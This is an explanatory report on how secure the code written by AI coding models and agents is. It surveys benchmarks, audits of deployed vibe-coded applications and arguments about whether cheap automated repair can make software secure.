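The 24.7% comes from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest tests of agents working in real projects. The researchers started with 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. They removed the code that had contained each flaw and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. Each vulnerability was used for three tasks, in which the agent had to replace a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks. Hidden tests then checked the features and attacked the running program.

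Six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best at writing code that both worked and passed the security tests, and succeeded on 25.1% of the tasks. No agent succeeded on 252 of the tasks.

In one task, the agent had to write a Java service that imports uploaded YAML files. Kimi K3 read the surrounding code, wrote the service and ran 33 of its own checks on it. The service passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used the YAML library's default loader, which lets an uploaded file create Java objects of any type. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed every test.

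Wu and colleagues work at the National University of Singapore and Alibaba. Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and task descriptions and was also one of the models tested, ranking in the middle.

Endor Labs' ranking of coding agents uses a similar design and, according to the company's *Is AI coding safe?*, builds on SusVibes, a Carnegie Mellon benchmark with 200 tasks from 108 Python projects. In the original SusVibes experiments, which Zhao summarised at ICML in 2026, the agent that most often wrote working code did so in 57% of tasks, and its code was also secure in 11.8% of tasks. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 87.2% for working code and 37.4% for code that was also secure, according to Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. Compagna reports 82.1% and 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

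Ilya Kabanov of the research firm The Weather Report also used SusVibes, along with CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short code snippets. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that four models attempted 200 tasks. They produced working code in 83% to 95% of cases, and code that both worked and avoided the flaw being tested for in 24% to 36%. Checkmarx, which sells application-security tools, paid for the study and says it had no control over the tests or conclusions. Its page about the study, *The Weather Report*, gives the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code instead of all answers. That would mean 20% to 34% of all answers passed both checks, so the difference is small.

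Other benchmarks test whole programs. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had models write the server side of web applications, then attacked the programs that worked. According to the project's leaderboard, about half of the working programs were insecure, and 62% of the best model's programs either didn't work or were vulnerable. These figures are for older models.

All these tests require the same program to work and to resist attack, as does Alibaba's SecCodeBench-V2. For its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), Veracode tested only security. It asked models to complete 80 short functions and graded the results with the static scanner it sells. The 11 newest models passed 56% of the time on average, ranging from 50% for the weakest to 68% for GPT-5.5. Code can pass a scan by leaving out the risky operation, though Veracode says a manual check of a small sample found this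 to be extremely rare.

### Whether newer models write safer code

Veracode's average has barely moved from the 55% in its first report, and the company's press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), says that security has stalled. By contrast, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) found that in all seven model families it tested, the newest flagship model wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest one. The study gave 32 models from these families the 119 tasks in CWEval, drew 100 programs per task from each model, and ran every program against functional tests and an attack.

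They measure the remaining problem as a gap:

gap = share of programs that work − share that work and are secure.

Among the newest flagship models, the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that both work and are secure ranges from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. 94% of Gemini's programs worked, and about 66% both worked and were secure. A model can write secure programs more often without narrowing the gap if its share of working programs rises just as fast, which is roughly what happened with Google's models.

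Veracode's choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Veracode tests four types of weakness with 20 tasks each. Across all the models it has tracked, the average pass rates are 87% for choosing sound cryptography, 83% for SQL injection, 15% for cross-site scripting (putting a visitor's text into a web page unfiltered) and 12% for log injection (letting an attacker forge log entries). Because models already pass most tasks for the first two types, the overall average will stay near the middle until they improve on the two hard ones. Santos de Moura and colleagues also found log injection in nearly all working programs, whatever the model. But their benchmark covers 31 types of weakness, and models have improved on many of the others.

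Some of the failures Veracode reports may also be harmless in practice. Log injection requires text from an outsider, but the model is given a single function, which often doesn't show whether a variable holds such text. Veracode acknowledges this difficulty.

Newer models can also introduce flaws that older ones avoided. In one CWEval task, the program has to search a text. Earlier models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search, while the newest flagship models treated the search term as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different strings. An attacker can then submit a pattern that takes so long to match that it ties up the program.

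Software libraries also affect the scores. When the task was to verify a signed login token, 73% of the working Go programs were vulnerable, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The usual flaw was accepting a signature algorithm that the programmer hadn't chosen. The Python library decodes a token only if the program specifies the algorithm, so the models had little opportunity to make this mistake.

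### Why these are not rates for ordinary code

Veracode designed each of its tasks to have at least one insecure solution. Most ordinary code does things that have no insecure solution, such as formatting a date or moving a button, so the failure rate Veracode measured can't be applied to all AI-written code. Veracode does apply it that way. It estimates that AI now writes about half of the code in teams that use it, and says that the failure rate "now applies to half a codebase".

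Studies of everyday code find much lower rates. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined pull requests that AI agents submitted and nobody commented on, and found that 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Schreiber and Tippe's study of 7,703 public files attributed to AI tools, about 12% of which had a detectable weakness. Rates were highest in Python. These figures are biased in the opposite direction, toward undercounting, because detection tools miss many flaws and "no net change" can mean that a pull request removed one flaw and added another.

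Benchmarks also miss flaws, because each task tests only for those its designers thought of. A program that passes the attack tests for SQL injection may still show one customer's orders to another. So although the published rates make ordinary code look less secure than it is, they overstate how many of the tested programs have no flaws.

The scores also don't show that AI writes worse code than people. Wu and colleagues built their tasks from vulnerabilities in existing projects, so the original developers' code would have scored zero on every one. Comparing that zero with Claude Fable 5's 25.1% would be unfair to the developers, because the benchmark includes only the cases they got wrong. A fair comparison would give both groups the same tasks, chosen without regard to who had failed them before.

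*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that few studies compare the security of AI-written and human-written code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared code that was probably AI-written with matched human code from real projects and found that the difference in security depended on the programming language.

*SWE-chat* (2026) compares changes made by people who use coding agents. The scanner Semgrep found 0.47 new problems per 1,000 lines in "vibe-coded" changes, where the user describes the change and the agent writes it. The rate was 0.15 when person and agent worked together and 0.12 when the person worked alone. This suggests that human involvement reduces security problems, but people may give agents different kinds of work from what they do themselves. If they delegate web pages and database queries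 and write the documentation themselves, vibe-coded changes will have a higher rate even if the agent would do the same work just as securely as a person.

### Prompts, reviews and neighbouring code

A benchmark score also depends on what the user asks for. Wu and colleagues repeated their test with one added sentence, asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities":

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | With reminder |
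|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four models, much of the original failure therefore came from inattention to security rather than inability to write secure code. The share of working code changed by at most about three percentage points.

Kabanov found a much smaller effect on the repository tasks, where a prompt to follow security best practice added only 1 to 8 percentage points. In the original SusVibes experiments, hints about the likely type of weakness added about 3 points and could lower the share of working code by as much as 7 points. The wording, models and tasks all differ between experiments, so there is no single figure for the effect of a reminder.

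More elaborate steps helped more in Kabanov's study. Having the model write a threat model first raised the share of working and secure answers to 43–49%, and a security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. These steps cost four to five times as much as writing the code alone. In several cases, the right defence appeared in the model's plan but not in its code. Checkmarx, whose products are one way to fill this gap, calls it an "execution gap", but researchers without that commercial interest have observed something similar.

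In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents copy flaws from nearby code. They removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked an agent to write it again. Each task had two versions, identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary safety check in one and lacked it in the other. With 20 tasks and five attempts at each, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known flaw in 91% of attempts when the neighbouring code was secure and in 42% when it wasn't. The average difference across five models was 35.4 percentage points.

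The security of existing code had a weaker effect when the agents didn't need that code. In a variant of BaxBench, agents wrote a new web application in a folder beside finished ones. Compared with having no finished applications nearby, insecure ones lowered the share of programs that were both working and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The C and C++ tests were less thorough, because a program counted as working if it compiled and as secure if it survived one known exploit.

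Warning the agents not to copy bugs reduced the effect in the C and C++ projects but did not eliminate it. Sun and colleagues also asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, and the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time on average. A review step looks promising, but the researchers tested it only on vulnerable code, so they did not measure false alarms, which were the main weakness of the detectors in paired tests.

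### Vulnerabilities in deployed software

Benchmarks can't show how many flaws reach users. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) looked for flaws in applications that were already online. They searched GitHub for traces left by Claude Code and by Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions. They kept projects in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. They then audited a random 200 of the 984 web applications that were publicly deployed.

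Four AI auditors produced 11,150 reports, which Deng and colleagues reduced to 2,125 possible vulnerabilities by merging duplicates. An AI agent and then human reviewers checked these and confirmed 1,186, about two thirds of which were of high or critical severity. The confirmed flaws affected 91% of the applications. One healthcare site exposed a large amount of customer information because it didn't properly control who could see it.

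This is the most direct evidence available that software built almost entirely by AI is often insecure. It doesn't show that AI is the cause, because the study has no matching group of applications built by people, and small web applications by inexperienced programmers might be just as insecure. The 90% rule also excludes most professional work. Google, for example, says that about 75% of its new code is AI-generated but that its engineers review it.

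Another approach is to start from published vulnerabilities and check whether AI-written code introduced them. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public list of those that it did. By 24 March 2026, the researchers had scanned 46,831 security advisories and linked 78 to AI tools.

Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives 0.17%, which probably understates the share of vulnerabilities caused by AI. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, the usual starting point for tracing a flaw back to the commit that introduced it. AI tools also don't always leave traces, and developers can remove them. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, gave the example of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that has more than 300 advisories and appears to be heavily vibe-coded. The team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them. Zhao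 estimates that the true total is five to ten times the number they detect, but this is a rough estimate extrapolated from projects like OpenClaw.

The count can also be too high, because a label on a commit shows that an AI tool took part, but a person may have written the faulty line. According to the site, its results may contain errors, and GPT-5.4 verified its recent entries. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) has the same difficulty with security fixes and describes its cases as candidates rather than verified AI work.

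Even a perfect count of AI-linked vulnerabilities would not show how many there are per line of AI-written code. If the count doubled in a year while the amount of AI-written code tripled, there would be fewer vulnerabilities per line, although users would face more in total.

### Whether cheap repair can make software secure

In *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that flaws in new code will still matter even if AI makes them easy to find and fix. His reason is that security depends on what the software is for, which neither code nor formal specifications ever state completely.

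In Saxe's example, only doctors with US citizenship may use a medical database, but the program also admits nurse practitioners with US citizenship. If the rule appears nowhere in the code, even a perfect analyst can't tell from the code that this is a flaw. Someone has to supply the rule, and sometimes people have to decide what it should be. By contrast, an overflow like the one in the invented function is a mistake in any program.

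A mathematical proof doesn't remove the problem. Someone might prove that a program handles all safe data correctly, then use it on downloads from trusted websites. If an attacker takes over one of those websites, the proof is still valid but doesn't cover the unsafe data the program may now receive. Modern software also depends on systems run by other organisations, whose code an analyst can't inspect. A search may also stop finding flaws because its method has reached its limit.

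Wu and colleagues' results fit this distinction. They grouped their tasks by the kind of defence needed and pooled the results of all six agents:

| Type of weakness | Scenarios | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of data | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation | 16 | 14.6% |
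| Requests to forbidden destinations | 7 | 2.4% |
| Exposing information | 8 | 0.7% |

The last four depend on rules that were not in the task, such as who may act or which data to withhold. The reminder to write secure code raised memory safety to about 50% for three models but hardly helped with exposed information or forbidden destinations. Agents can't follow rules they don't know, but a careful agent could ask what the rules are or choose a cautious default.

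However, unstated rules explain only a small part of the failures. Leaving out those four types raises the pooled success rate from about 21% to 26%. Most of the remaining failures involve flaws that an agent could have avoided with a check or a safer function, without learning anything about the organisation. Models could improve a great deal before reaching the limit Saxe describes.

There is still a strong case for cheap repair, even when it is imperfect, and Saxe makes it too. Attackers have many options, but AI could make it expensive for them to find an exploitable flaw before defenders do, especially in code that many other programs rely on. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, agents copied safety checks as well as flaws, so correcting old code should also make the new code that agents write beside it safer.

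Saxe's argument shows that no amount of searching can establish that software is secure. The case for cheap repair doesn't depend on such proof; it requires only that each round of fixes leave the software harder to attack than before. A bad patch may not do so, because it can add a new flaw or show attackers where an old one remains.

Fixes that are cheap to generate become expensive if people have to check them. Haynes calculates that Claude Fable 5.1 produced secure fixes on Endor Labs' tasks for about $10 each, 47% less than Claude Opus 5, but that the same run created about $7,800 of human review. A reviewer has to read every patch to learn which ones are secure. Endor Labs sells tools for this problem, but the same reasoning applies to any buyer. Automated repair should save the most money on flaws like buffer overflows in widely used libraries, where automatic checks can reject many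 bad patches before anyone reads them and each good patch protects many programs.
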